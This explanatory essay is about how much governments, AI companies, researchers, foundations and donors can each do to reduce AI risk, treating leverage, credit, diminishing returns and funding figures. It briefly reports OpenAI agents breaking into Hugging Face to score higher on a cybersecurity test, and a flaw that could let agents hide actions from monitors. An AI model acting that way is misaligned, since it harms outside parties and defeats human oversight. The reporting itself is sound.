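# How much governments, AI companies, researchers, foundations and individual donors can each do to reduce risks from AI

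## Who can act on AI risk, and what leverage means

Governments try to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) by writing rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The companies test, restrict and occasionally delay those models. Researchers look for ways to make the systems safer, and foundations and private donors pay for research, advocacy and election campaigns. How much each can accomplish is a practical question for anyone with a vote, a job or money to give. A legislator may have one vote, a company head the power to halt a training run, a researcher a year of work, a foundation $100 million and an individual donor $5,000. Each can do something about the risks, but their resources differ so much that it is hard even to say what it would mean for one to matter more than another.

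Dario Amodei, who runs the frontier developer Anthropic, names severe risks from AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): loss of control over AI systems, misuse of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. People who disagree about these risks will also rank the actors differently. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei holds that the size of the risk depends heavily on how carefully developers train and test their models, which puts company heads near the top of the ranking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this hopeful picture without arguing for it. If the danger is larger than Amodei supposes, binding rules matter more, and good practice inside one company matters less. Dave Karpf, a long-time critic of technology executives' manifestos, accepts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*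 (2026) that a commercial race makes matters worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself at all. Someone who thinks such catastrophes very unlikely will see little for any of the five groups to do.

### The five actors

Legislators control their own votes, the text of the bills they introduce and the questions they ask in hearings, but they can only influence whether a bill becomes law. Roughly one in nine state AI bills introduced in 2025 was enacted (131 of 1,134), according to a count by the technology trade group CCIA in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

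Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, wrote HB 286, one of the bills that failed in 2026. It applied to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and would have required the large ones to publish safety plans and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A House committee approved it without dissent, but the bill failed in the Senate after the White House told the majority leader there that it was "categorically opposed" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia withdrew the bill himself and plans to bring it back. Elections usually limit what legislators can do, but Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the June primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5.

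A state law that passes may not last. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. Colorado rewrote its AI act before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against the act, and the privacy group EPIC complained that the new version removed important safety and testing requirements, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports.

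Members of Congress have wider powers, but some members have more power than others. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a report that some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. Everyone in Congress is also limited by how much they know and how fast they can act. A commentary on Lawfare, a legal-affairs site, warns that many bills treat AI as a static technology and that their definitions may not cover the models that exist in a few years. A fixed threshold like Utah's 10^26 operations could become outdated in this way. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Tolkien's slow-moving Treebeard.

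The head of a frontier developer can act the same day. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimates that the new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. After another incident in September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, for 11 days by its own account in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

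Those pauses lasted days or weeks. Amodei thinks that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*), but no company head can secure that much time alone. Competition is the main reason. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma: every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but each does better by pressing on, whatever the others do. Law is another reason, since Amodei concedes that some useful kinds of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and need government support.

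So company heads turn to governments, but their reputations make them less persuasive. In June 2026, Amodei proposed giving the government legal power to block dangerous AI deployments. Axios's *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Karpf points out that the company was winning the race it deplored and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A legislator might therefore discount the proposal because it came from Amodei, even if it is sound.

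Over a year, a researcher can choose which question to study, what to report and whether to stay in the job, but what anyone does with the findings is mostly up to others. In 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The reviewers found what the company had missed, but they depended on the company for both access and repairs. Researchers also cannot know at the start of a year whether their work will find anything.

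Employees of AI companies can also speak out together. In July 2026, more than 1,200 of them, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatures of such senior people are fair evidence that they do not believe they can coordinate a slowdown from inside their companies.

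A foundation with $100 million controls whom it pays, for how long and on what conditions, and everything after that depends on other people. It does not have to keep customers or win elections, but its staff must judge work they do not do themselves, and tax law restricts what it may do to influence legislation.

A donor with $5,000 faces fewer legal restrictions than a foundation, has no committee to persuade, and can give the money away immediately, but it is hard to know where to give it. In *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, Eevee (2025) lists several advocacy groups and says it is hard to tell at a glance which most need money or use it best. A foundation can pay someone to find out, but if a donor of $5,000 spends a week checking carefully, that time may be worth more than the gift.

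### Leverage

*Leverage* here means the expected change in risk that an actor causes per unit of the money, working time or authority it controls. The usual measure of that change is the *basis point*, one hundredth of a percentage point of the probability of a catastrophe. A fall from 5 per cent to 4.99 per cent is one basis point, and a $1 million grant that causes it has a leverage of one basis point per million dollars. "Expected" means weighted by probability, so a one-in-ten chance of lowering the risk by ten basis points also counts as one basis point.

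As a formula:

leverage = (risk if the actor had done otherwise − risk given what the actor did) ÷ units used

The top line is the actor's *counterfactual impact*, the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the actor had acted differently. In July 2025, for example, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. If any one of the 99 had voted the other way, the Senate would still have removed the moratorium, by 98 to 2, so no single vote had a counterfactual impact on the result, although the 99 together decided it. Formulas exist for dividing the credit in such cases. The top line can also be negative. A pause that let a less careful rival take the lead would raise the risk, which is why Amodei insists that no slowdown should let China overtake the United States and its allies.

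*Marginal value* is the value of the next dollar or hour, as opposed to the average value of those already spent. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, received a very large grant from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. According to the list that Eevee quotes, a further gift to the institute's lobbying arm might do less good than one elsewhere because of this grant. The institute's past spending may have done a lot of good on average, but its best uses for money may already be funded. Donors who choose by track record alone are judging by that average rather than by the marginal value of their own gift.

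The actors with the most total influence can have the least leverage per unit of resources. In an invented example, a government spends $10 billion on a licensing regime that lowers the risk by 100 basis points, a foundation spends $100 million and lowers it by 2 basis points, and a person gives $5,000 and lowers it by 0.0002 basis points.

| Actor | Spends | Lowers risk by | Leverage per $1 million |
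|---|---|---|---|
| Government | $10 billion | 100 basis points | 0.01 basis points |
| Foundation | $100 million | 2 basis points | 0.02 basis points |
| Person | $5,000 | 0.0002 basis points | 0.04 basis points |

The government does fifty times as much as the foundation in total, but half as much per dollar. The person has the most leverage but a very small total effect. A thousand such people, let alone a million, can't be assumed to achieve the same rate, because small funding gaps fill quickly and the marginal value of money falls as they do. The last column, which shows leverage, is the relevant one for someone deciding what to do with $5,000, while the middle column, which shows the total, is more useful for judging whether governments matter.

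The invented numbers are all in dollars, but votes and working years are not, so comparing them with money requires an exchange rate. A rough rate for researchers is easy to calculate. If a year of research costs $200,000 in salary and overheads (an assumed figure), then $100 million pays for 500 years of research and $5,000 pays for about nine days. Authority is harder to convert into dollars. Nobody can lawfully buy a senator's vote, and a company head cannot sell the power to halt a training run. How much it costs to change such a person's mind is an empirical question.

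### What a gift may do under US law

In the United States, what a donor's money can fund depends on the recipient's legal form. A charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code can receive tax-deductible gifts, but it must stay out of election campaigns and limit its lobbying, as the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* explains. Most charities can choose to have their lobbying limit set by a sliding scale, which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, describes in *Measuring lobbying activity*. Under this scale, a charity may spend on lobbying 20 per cent of its first $500,000 of yearly spending, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the next $500,000 and 5 per cent of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. A charity that spends $2 million a year can therefore spend $250,000 on lobbying, or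 an eighth of its budget, while one that spends $100 million can spend $1 million, or one per cent. A charity that exceeds its limit owes a 25 per cent tax on the excess and may lose its tax exemption if it overspends heavily across four years. Private foundations cannot choose this scale, and the IRS applies a separate set of taxes to their lobbying.

Social welfare organisations, under section 501(c)(4), may make lobbying their main activity. The IRS also allows them some campaign work so long as it is not their primary activity. They may pay for independent expenditures, which are messages for or against a candidate that they do not coordinate with any campaign (Bolder Advocacy, *Election Year Activities for 501(c)(4) Social Welfare Organizations*, 2018), and they need not reveal their donors (Alliance for Justice, *Primer on Social Welfare Organizations*, 2018). Gifts to them are not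 deductible. A donor who itemises deductions and pays tax at a combined rate of one third can give $1.50 to a charity for the same after-tax cost as $1 to a 501(c)(4), so a dollar given to the 501(c)(4) has to do 50% more good than a dollar given to the charity to justify the choice. Many Americans take the standard deduction instead, and they lose less by giving to a 501(c)(4) because, since the 2026 tax year, they can deduct cash gifts to charities only up to $1,000 a year, or $2,000 for a couple filing jointly. Eevee argues that an individual's dollar is worth more to 501(c)(4) groups than to charities, other things being equal, because large foundations can readily fill a charity's funding gap but the law restricts their gifts to 501(c)(4) groups.

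Gifts made directly to a candidate's campaign are called hard money, and federal law caps them. The caps below come from the Federal Election Commission's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025). Primary and general elections count separately, so one person could give a candidate $7,000 over the cycle (Inside Political Law, 2025). The candidate limits ran until 3 November 2026, and the others run until the end of that year (Political Law Briefing, 2025). The commission adjusts most of the limits for inflation in odd-numbered years, but the $5,000 limit for political action committees (PACs) stays fixed, and state rules cover candidates for state office (Renaud, *FEC Raises Individual Federal Contribution Limits for 2025-2026 Election Cycle*, 2025).

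| Recipient | Limit on one person's gift | Deductible | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) charity | None | Yes | Limited lobbying, no campaigning |
| 501(c)(4) organisation | None | No | Unlimited lobbying; campaigning if not its primary activity |
| Federal candidate | $3,500 per election | No | Run a campaign |
| PAC that gives to candidates | $5,000 a year | No | Pass on capped gifts |
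| National party committee | $44,300 a year | No | Support its candidates |
| Super PAC | None | No | Spend without limit on elections, without coordinating with candidates |

Under the same post, Zach Stein-Perlman commented that some gifts to politicians and PACs seemed five times as impactful as gifts to the best 501(c)(4) groups. He didn't explain how he got this figure, so it is one informed person's impression. He also warned that such gifts are public, which may deter donors whose employer or profession expects neutrality.

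A small donor's gift is a tiny share of the money in political channels that have no contribution limits. Public First, a political group that favours stricter AI rules and counts Amodei among its funders, put more than $63 million into the 2026 midterm elections, and its opponent Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. A gift of $5,000 would have been about one part in 12,600 of Public First's total. The same donor could give as much as a billionaire directly to a candidate's campaign, because everyone is limited to $3,500 per election.

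## How to divide credit and value an extra dollar or hour

In the Senate's 99 to 1 vote on state AI laws, no single senator had a counterfactual impact. In small groups, individual impacts often add up to more than the total. Suppose a state passes an AI safety law only because a donor pays for a study, a researcher carries it out and a legislator turns it into a bill. If any one of them had not acted, there would be no law, so each can correctly claim a counterfactual impact of 100 per cent, even though the three claims add up to 300 per cent.

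### Dividing the credit

The *Shapley value*, a rule from cooperative game theory, divides the credit so that the shares add up to the whole. It averages each party's contribution over every order in which the parties could have joined. Three parties can join in six orders. In each order, the law becomes possible only when the last party joins, so the last party gets all the credit. Each party comes last in two of the six orders and therefore gets one third of the credit.

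If a second donor would have paid for the study had the first not done so, neither donor has any counterfactual impact, because the law would have passed with only one of them. The four parties can join in 24 orders, and in each order the credit goes to whoever completes the set of the researcher, the legislator and at least one donor.

| Party | Counterfactual impact | Orders in which this party completes the set | Shapley value |
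|---|---|---|---|
| Each donor | 0 | 2 of 24 | 1/12 |
| Researcher | 100% | 10 of 24 | 5/12 |
| Legislator | 100% | 10 of 24 | 5/12 |

Each donor completes the set in two orders, those in which the donor arrives third, after the researcher and the legislator. The researcher completes it in ten orders. Six are the orders in which the researcher comes last, and the other four are those in which the researcher comes third, after the legislator and one donor. The legislator also completes the set in ten orders.

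More donors would shrink the donors' credit further. With ten interchangeable donors, each gets 1/660 of the credit and together they get 1/66, while the researcher and the legislator get almost half each. The same happens to job applicants. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, imagines a post in which someone can do 100 units of good, with three equally able applicants who would otherwise be idle. The organisation that created the post gets 75 units of credit and each applicant gets 8.3. If there were only one applicant, the organisation and the applicant would get 50 each.

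Sempere argues for the Shapley value because it has properties that most people would want in any division of credit. The shares add up to the total, equal contributors get equal shares, someone who never makes a difference gets nothing, and nobody gets a larger share by joining late. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero, but it would be odd to say that nobody deserves credit for it. A donor who waits until a bill already has a sponsor and a finished study also shouldn't be able to claim all the credit for the law.

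Sempere goes further and argues that people should use Shapley values to decide what to do. In one of his examples, twenty people can either work together on a project worth 100 units, which fails if anyone drops out, or work separately on projects worth 10 units each. Each person who joins the shared project has a counterfactual impact of 100, compared with 10 for working alone. If they all maximise counterfactual impact, they produce 100 units instead of the 200 they could have produced separately. The Shapley value of joining is only 5, compared with 10 for working alone, so people who maximise Shapley value will work separately.

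In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued against choosing by one's share of the total benefit. In his example, four people are enough to rescue 100 trapped miners, and five are available. One of the five could instead save ten other people alone. Choosing by share would favor helping with the miners, since a quarter of 100 lives is 25. But the other four can save the miners without this person, so the right comparison is between 110 people saved if the person leaves and 100 if they stay. Shapley values have the same problem, because splitting the credit for the miners among all five potential rescuers gives each of them 20 lives, which is still more than ten.

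I think Parfit's objection succeeds and choices should follow counterfactuals. Sempere's twenty people go wrong because each looks at a personal score instead of choosing the best available outcome. If they can talk to each other, they will see that working separately produces 200 units and the shared project only 100. If nineteen have irrevocably committed to the shared project, the twentieth should join, since that produces 100 units and working alone produces only 10. Someone who compared those 10 units with a Shapley share of 5 would wrongly choose to work alone. Sempere does point out that Shapley and counterfactual values agree when there is only one agent, and someone whose partners can no longer change their minds is close to that position.

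Shapley values also depend on how finely one divides the parties. If the law needed both a sponsor and a committee chair, there would be four essential parties and the donor's share would fall from a third to a quarter, though the donor did nothing different. In Sempere's invented example of a vaccination programme, a charity that sends reminders spends $0.40 per vaccination credited to it when the government counts as one party, and about $2.20 when he splits the government into ten agencies. The charity still comes out cheaper than the government, but its figure rises about fivefold only because the parties are counted differently. One must also guess what every possible combination of parties would have achieved, and ten parties can form 1,024 combinations.

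The Shapley value is more useful for checking claims after the fact. If the donor, the researcher's employer and the legislator's office each spent $100,000, each can report that it obtained a law for $100,000, even though another law like it would cost $300,000. Adding together several organisations' claims about the same success would therefore count it more than once.

The Shapley value also helps assign blame. Sempere imagines ten people who each copy and release a harmful AI model, where the first release does all the damage. Each can truthfully say that the harm would have happened anyway, but under the Shapley value each is responsible for a tenth of it. AI companies caught in their prisoner's dilemma can make the same excuse.

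### Diminishing returns

A donor who knows exactly what a past gift caused still has to estimate what the next one would cause. Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, a now-closed research centre at Oxford, proposed a rule of thumb that in fields with many different problems, benefits tend to rise with the logarithm of the resources people put in. This is because the problems vary enormously in the resources they need, and people tend to solve the valuable ones that need few resources first.

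In symbols, if x is the money already in the field, the total benefit is k·ln(x) plus a constant, where k measures how much the field can achieve. The marginal value of a dollar is the slope of that curve, k/x. If k is the same in two fields, a dollar added to one with $10 million does 40 times as much good as a dollar added to one with $400 million. Doubling the smaller field's funding to $20 million does as much good as doubling the larger field's to $800 million.

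Cotton-Barratt shows how one might estimate k from past progress. Suppose that spending on medical research grows by 3 per cent a year and adds six months of healthy life expectancy per decade, or 0.6 months a year. Each 3 per cent increase in total resources then buys about 0.6 months, so k is roughly 20 months. Most of the evidence for the rule similarly compares progress with growth in resources. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially, as one would expect if returns were logarithmic. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has followed a similar pattern, though Cotton-Barratt concedes that this pattern may have other causes.

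The factor of 40 assumes that k is the same in both fields, but the field with $400 million may be larger because it has more worth doing. If its k is 40 times as high, the next dollar does the same good in either field. The factor may also be smaller for new fields. Cotton-Barratt cites Roland Wagner-Döbler's finding that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root of that total in young ones. Under square-root returns, the smaller field's advantage drops from 40 to about 6. Work on AI risk is young enough that this lower figure could be nearer the truth, though counting first-rate contributors is a rough way to measure progress.

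Sometimes the next dollar is worth more than the one before it. Fixed costs are one reason. An organisation that needs $300,000 to hire a director and two staff gets little from its first $100,000 and a great deal from its third. Voting thresholds are another, since a campaign that raises support for a bill from 40 senators to 45 has not passed it. The value of a dollar can also depend on other inputs. Another $1 million for policy research may be nearly worthless until a legislator agrees to introduce a bill, and very valuable after that. A small field is therefore promising only if someone can supply what it lacks besides money.

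### Funging

The amount a gift adds to a project can be much smaller than the gift. If a large funder would have paid for the project anyway, the gift frees the large funder's money for something else, which is what donors call *funging*. The value of the gift is then

value = (1 − p) × v(project) + p × v(large funder's next-best grant)

where p is the chance that the large funder would have paid and v is the good done per dollar. Take a project worth 1.5 per dollar, an 80 per cent chance that a foundation would have funded it, and a next-best grant worth 1. The gift is worth 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.1. A less impressive project worth 1.2, with only a 10 per cent chance of foundation money, comes to 1.18 and is the better choice.

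Funging does little harm when the large funder spends the freed money nearly as well. It does more harm if the money leaves the field or goes unspent. If the freed dollar is worth only 0.2, the value of the gift in the example falls from 1.1 to 0.46. So a donor needs to guess both what a foundation would fund without the gift and what it would do with the money it saved.

One of Sempere's examples has the same structure. A malaria charity spends $1 million on bed nets, and without it the British aid department would have spent $500,000 on them. The department instead spends that money on something half as good, so the charity's counterfactual impact is worth $750,000 of nets. Gifts can also attract money. If the charity's commitment draws $400,000 from the Gates Foundation, which would otherwise have used it half as well, the charity's impact is worth $1.2 million. Similarly, a gift can be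 worth more than its face value if a foundation's matching grant depends on it.

Rowe (2025), in *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less*, applies the same reasoning to people who influence other donors, arguing that they should take credit only for the improvement over what the donor would have done otherwise. Moving $1 million from a project worth 95 units per dollar to one worth 105 adds 10 million units. Moving $1 million from something useless to a project worth 10 units per dollar adds just as much, although that project looks far less impressive. Rowe has worked at charities that got at least 80 per cent of their income from one funder, and he suspects that much of the advice given to careful funders like these moves money between similar options. Someone who persuades a legislature to pay for AI testing should likewise subtract the value of whatever else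 the money would have bought.

Rowe admits that the best options may differ so widely that moving money between them matters a lot, and that talented staff could have better things to do than improve mediocre grants. Caroline Mills, a fundraiser with ten years' experience, replied that donors with no existing interest in a cause rarely change their minds. Suppose an adviser persuades one in two impact-minded donors but only one in twenty others. Trying to redirect one of Rowe's $1 million gifts then has an expected value of 5 million units with an impact-minded donor and 500,000 with any other. The gain from persuading the other donors would have to be ten times as large to make up the difference.

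One person's working time can also replace another's. Suppose that a researcher would do 1.5 units of good an hour in a job at a safety organisation, and that the runner-up would do 1.3. If the researcher takes the job, the runner-up does 0.8 units an hour elsewhere, for a total of 2.3. If the researcher declines, the total is 1.3 plus whatever the researcher does instead. Taking the job therefore does more good only if that other work is worth less than 1 unit an hour. This threshold is lower than the 1.5 units the researcher would produce in the job because the runner-up would have done most of that good anyway.

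### When to spend

Money can also wait. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, starts from a standard formula for the share of a fund that its owner should spend each year:

spending rate = (rγ − r + δ) ÷ γ

Here r is the real interest rate, δ is the rate at which the funder discounts the future, and γ describes how quickly the value of extra spending falls as more is spent in the same year. With r at 5 per cent and γ at 2, a patient funder with a δ of 0.5 per cent should spend 2.75 per cent of the fund each year, while an impatient one with a δ of 5 per cent should spend 5 per cent.

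This answer applies to a funder acting alone. When two such funders support the same cause, Trammell finds that small differences in patience can push them to extremes. In the simplest case, the impatient funder does all the spending at first and the patient one does all of it later. The impatient funder can also spend faster than it would alone, because it knows the patient one will cover the later years. Real funders do differ in patience. In a survey of 377 donors in the effective altruism movement that Trammell cites, 44 per cent did not discount the future at all just because it comes later, while 10 per cent discounted it by 5 per cent a year or more.

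On this account, a small donor who thinks that the large foundations spend too fast should invest and wait. But Trammell's model assumes fixed budgets, constant rates and an infinite future in which spending is always useful. Anyone who expects the outcome of AI development to be decided within a decade or two will reject the last assumption. A 10 per cent chance each year that the opportunity disappears has the same effect as adding ten percentage points to δ, and raises the patient funder's spending rate in the example from 2.75 to 7.75 per cent. Cotton-Barratt (2015) also argues, in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, that more people will probably work on these risks later, so diminishing returns make work more valuable now, while the field is small.

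*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money for AI risk and divides it between research, influence over AI developers, and savings. Research and influence both add to "preparedness". As preparedness grows, the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) turns out well follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle, and slowly again at the end. In the model, the best share of the fund to spend each year from 2022 to 2030 depended on when AGI would arrive and how hard it would be to make safe.

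| Difficulty | AGI around 2030 | AGI around 2040 | AGI around 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Actual spending at the time was at most 3 per cent a year. The bottom row varies most because of the S-shaped curve. If the problem is hard and time is short, the funder has to spend quickly to reach the steep part of the curve. If there is plenty of time, the funder does better to save until it can afford to reach that part.

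The same curve also makes large budgets more useful than they would be under logarithmic returns. When Cook and Corlouer raised the starting fund tenfold, from $400 million to $4 billion, their measure of success (the probability of a good outcome, discounted for delay) rose from 0.092 to 0.317. Another tenfold increase, to $40 billion, raised it to 0.668. Logarithmic returns would make the two gains equal, but the second was about 50% larger. Each added dollar still achieved only about one-sixth as much in the second increase as in the first.

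The inputs are unreliable. The model has around 40 adjustable settings, and Cook writes that he sometimes spent no more than five minutes choosing a value. He assumed that the fund would grow by 20 per cent a year at first, and that influence over AI developers would eventually cost 50 times what it did in 2015. The starting $4 billion was a share of the movement's estimated $32.3 billion of wealth, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the next month. In this model, a smaller fund should spend more slowly. But forecasters on the site Metaculus then expected AGI around 2040, and by July 2026 their forecast had moved to October 2032, which is a reason to spend faster.

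Cook and Corlouer think that the model's worst weakness is its treatment of safety research paid for by others. If outsiders do a great deal of it, the funder's own schedule hardly matters. I'd trust the percentages less than the general result that someone who expects AGI soon should spend much faster than a normal endowment does. A follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook 2022), estimates the benefit of correcting a mistaken timeline. If a funder who was nearly certain of a middling date learns that AGI is coming soon and adjusts its spending, it does 40 per cent better by the model's measure. If it learns that AGI is coming later and adjusts, it does 20 per cent better.

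### How much a whole society should spend

To estimate how much a government should spend, the economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value a life when they write safety rules. At that value, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than the country's yearly output (GDP) per person. Spread over twenty years, that is more than 5 per cent of GDP a year. This figure is a ceiling because it is the value of removing the risk completely.

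How much society should spend depends on how much risk the money removes, and nobody has measured that. Jones's baseline assumes a 1 per cent chance of extinction from AI within ten years. It also assumes that half of this risk cannot be removed at any level of spending, and that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest. It gives no weight to future generations. In his March 2025 draft, the best policy under these assumptions is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the ten years. Across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the best share averages 8.1 per cent. It is at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the simulations and zero in 33 per cent, mostly where the risk is small or money does little to reduce it.

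These percentages do not fit Jones's own valuation. He values removing all the avoidable risk at 60 per cent of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years would cost 158 per cent of one year's GDP and remove only two thirds of that risk. The formula seems to count the 60 per cent as an annual payment, when it is a one-off total. Spread over the decade, that total comes to 6 per cent a year for removing all the avoidable risk. If so, even the first dollar would buy only about 42 cents' worth of safety on the baseline assumptions. Jones still concludes in the published chapter that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year can be justified in most scenarios, though he told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he can't give the exact number.

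Using another model, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year, for ever, to avoid even a risk of about 1 per cent. They assume that the payment removes the danger entirely and that AI would otherwise raise economic growth to 30 per cent a year, which greatly increases the value of the future that could be lost. The figure is therefore also an upper limit on what safety is worth, and it cannot be used to estimate what a particular programme would achieve.

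In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley estimate that a package of specific measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume that the package would cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure that the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7 per cent a year for ten years, that is $646 billion, still well above the cost.

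About 80 per cent of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, so the argument does not depend on concern for future generations. Shulman and Thornley regard this as a political strength. Officials already use ordinary cost-benefit analysis for roads and pollution, but voters would reject the sacrifices a government would have to impose if it put overwhelming weight on people not yet born.

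The weak point of the argument is the estimate that the package would reduce risk by ten basis points. Shulman and Thornley defend the figure as a low bar and think 50 is a better estimate, but they do not derive either number from evidence about the measures. The package breaks even at about six basis points. On Jones's baseline curve, which allows for no cheap early gains, $400 billion would remove only about half a basis point of AI risk, a twentieth of Shulman and Thornley's low bar. This difference over how much risk the money would remove matters more than anything the economists say about the value of a life.

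AI is also a small part of the package. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the $319.6 billion in itemised costs, and biological defences for about $300 billion. Shulman and Thornley don't estimate separately what the AI spending would achieve. On their cautious figures, reducing the risk by one basis point is worth about $65 billion to Americans, so a $10 billion AI programme would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by 0.15 basis points.

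## Spending and staffing records

Shulman and Thornley's package would spend at most about $1 billion a year on AI safety and governance. Private funders may already be giving more than that. The forecasts in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a list of thirteen funders that the donation website Manifund keeps up to date, total about $1.85 billion for 2026, compared with about $566 million in 2025. More than half of the 2026 money would come from Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Coefficient's own count, in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, differs from Manifund's.

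| Actor | Year | Figure | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $409 million | Published grants from two funds, one of them not only for AI | Manifund |
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $351 million | Commitments to technical safety, security and field-building | Coefficient Giving |
| Coefficient Giving | 2026 | Over $1 billion | Forecast commitments to the same work | Coefficient Giving |
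| OpenAI Foundation | 2025 | $0 | Grants for AI safety | Manifund |
| OpenAI Foundation | 2026 | $250 million | An outside estimate from partial announcements | Manifund |
| Longview Philanthropy | 2025 | $60 million | Donors' money it directed to AI safety | Manifund |
| Longview Philanthropy | 2026 | $200 million | A target | Manifund |
| Macroscopic | 2026 | $100 million | The most it plans to give, in all its areas | Manifund |
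| Astralis Foundation | 2026 | $100 million | A target for money mobilised | Manifund |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | $35 million | Recommended grants, mostly on AI | Manifund |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2026 | $64 million | Expected payments from its main round | Manifund |
| Seven smaller funders | 2026 | $138 million | Forecasts and estimates | Manifund |
| UK AI Security Institute and partners | Total | Over £27 million | The Alignment Project, a pooled research fund | Manifund |
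| US research agencies | 2026 | $1.5 million per award | One-year university grants under the AI Forge programme | Manifund |
| Nvidia | Five years from 2026 | $250 million | Stated value of computing power for UK safety and security research | Manifund |
| Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | Since 2023 | Over $10 million | A fund for outside safety research | Manifund |

### How firm the philanthropic figures are

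Manifund reached $409 million by adding up the 2025 grants that Coefficient published for two of its funds. The AI fund accounts for $324 million. The other $85 million comes from a fund that supports work on catastrophic risks outside the dedicated AI and biosecurity funds, according to Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*. Some of that money probably has little to do with AI. Coefficient's own total of $351 million leaves out biosecurity, which received another $65 million, and the description of that figure doesn't mention policy work. The two totals differ by $58 million, nearly as much as Longview directed to AI safety in the whole year.

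Public grant lists also lag far behind funding decisions. In mid-October 2026, Coefficient's database listed $287 million of grants from the two funds for the year so far, although Coefficient had committed $352 million in August alone. The database did not yet include Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Coefficient's grantmakers also recommended multi-year grants, including $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. If Coefficient counts such grants in full when it approves them, its 2026 total will exceed what its grantees can spend that year.

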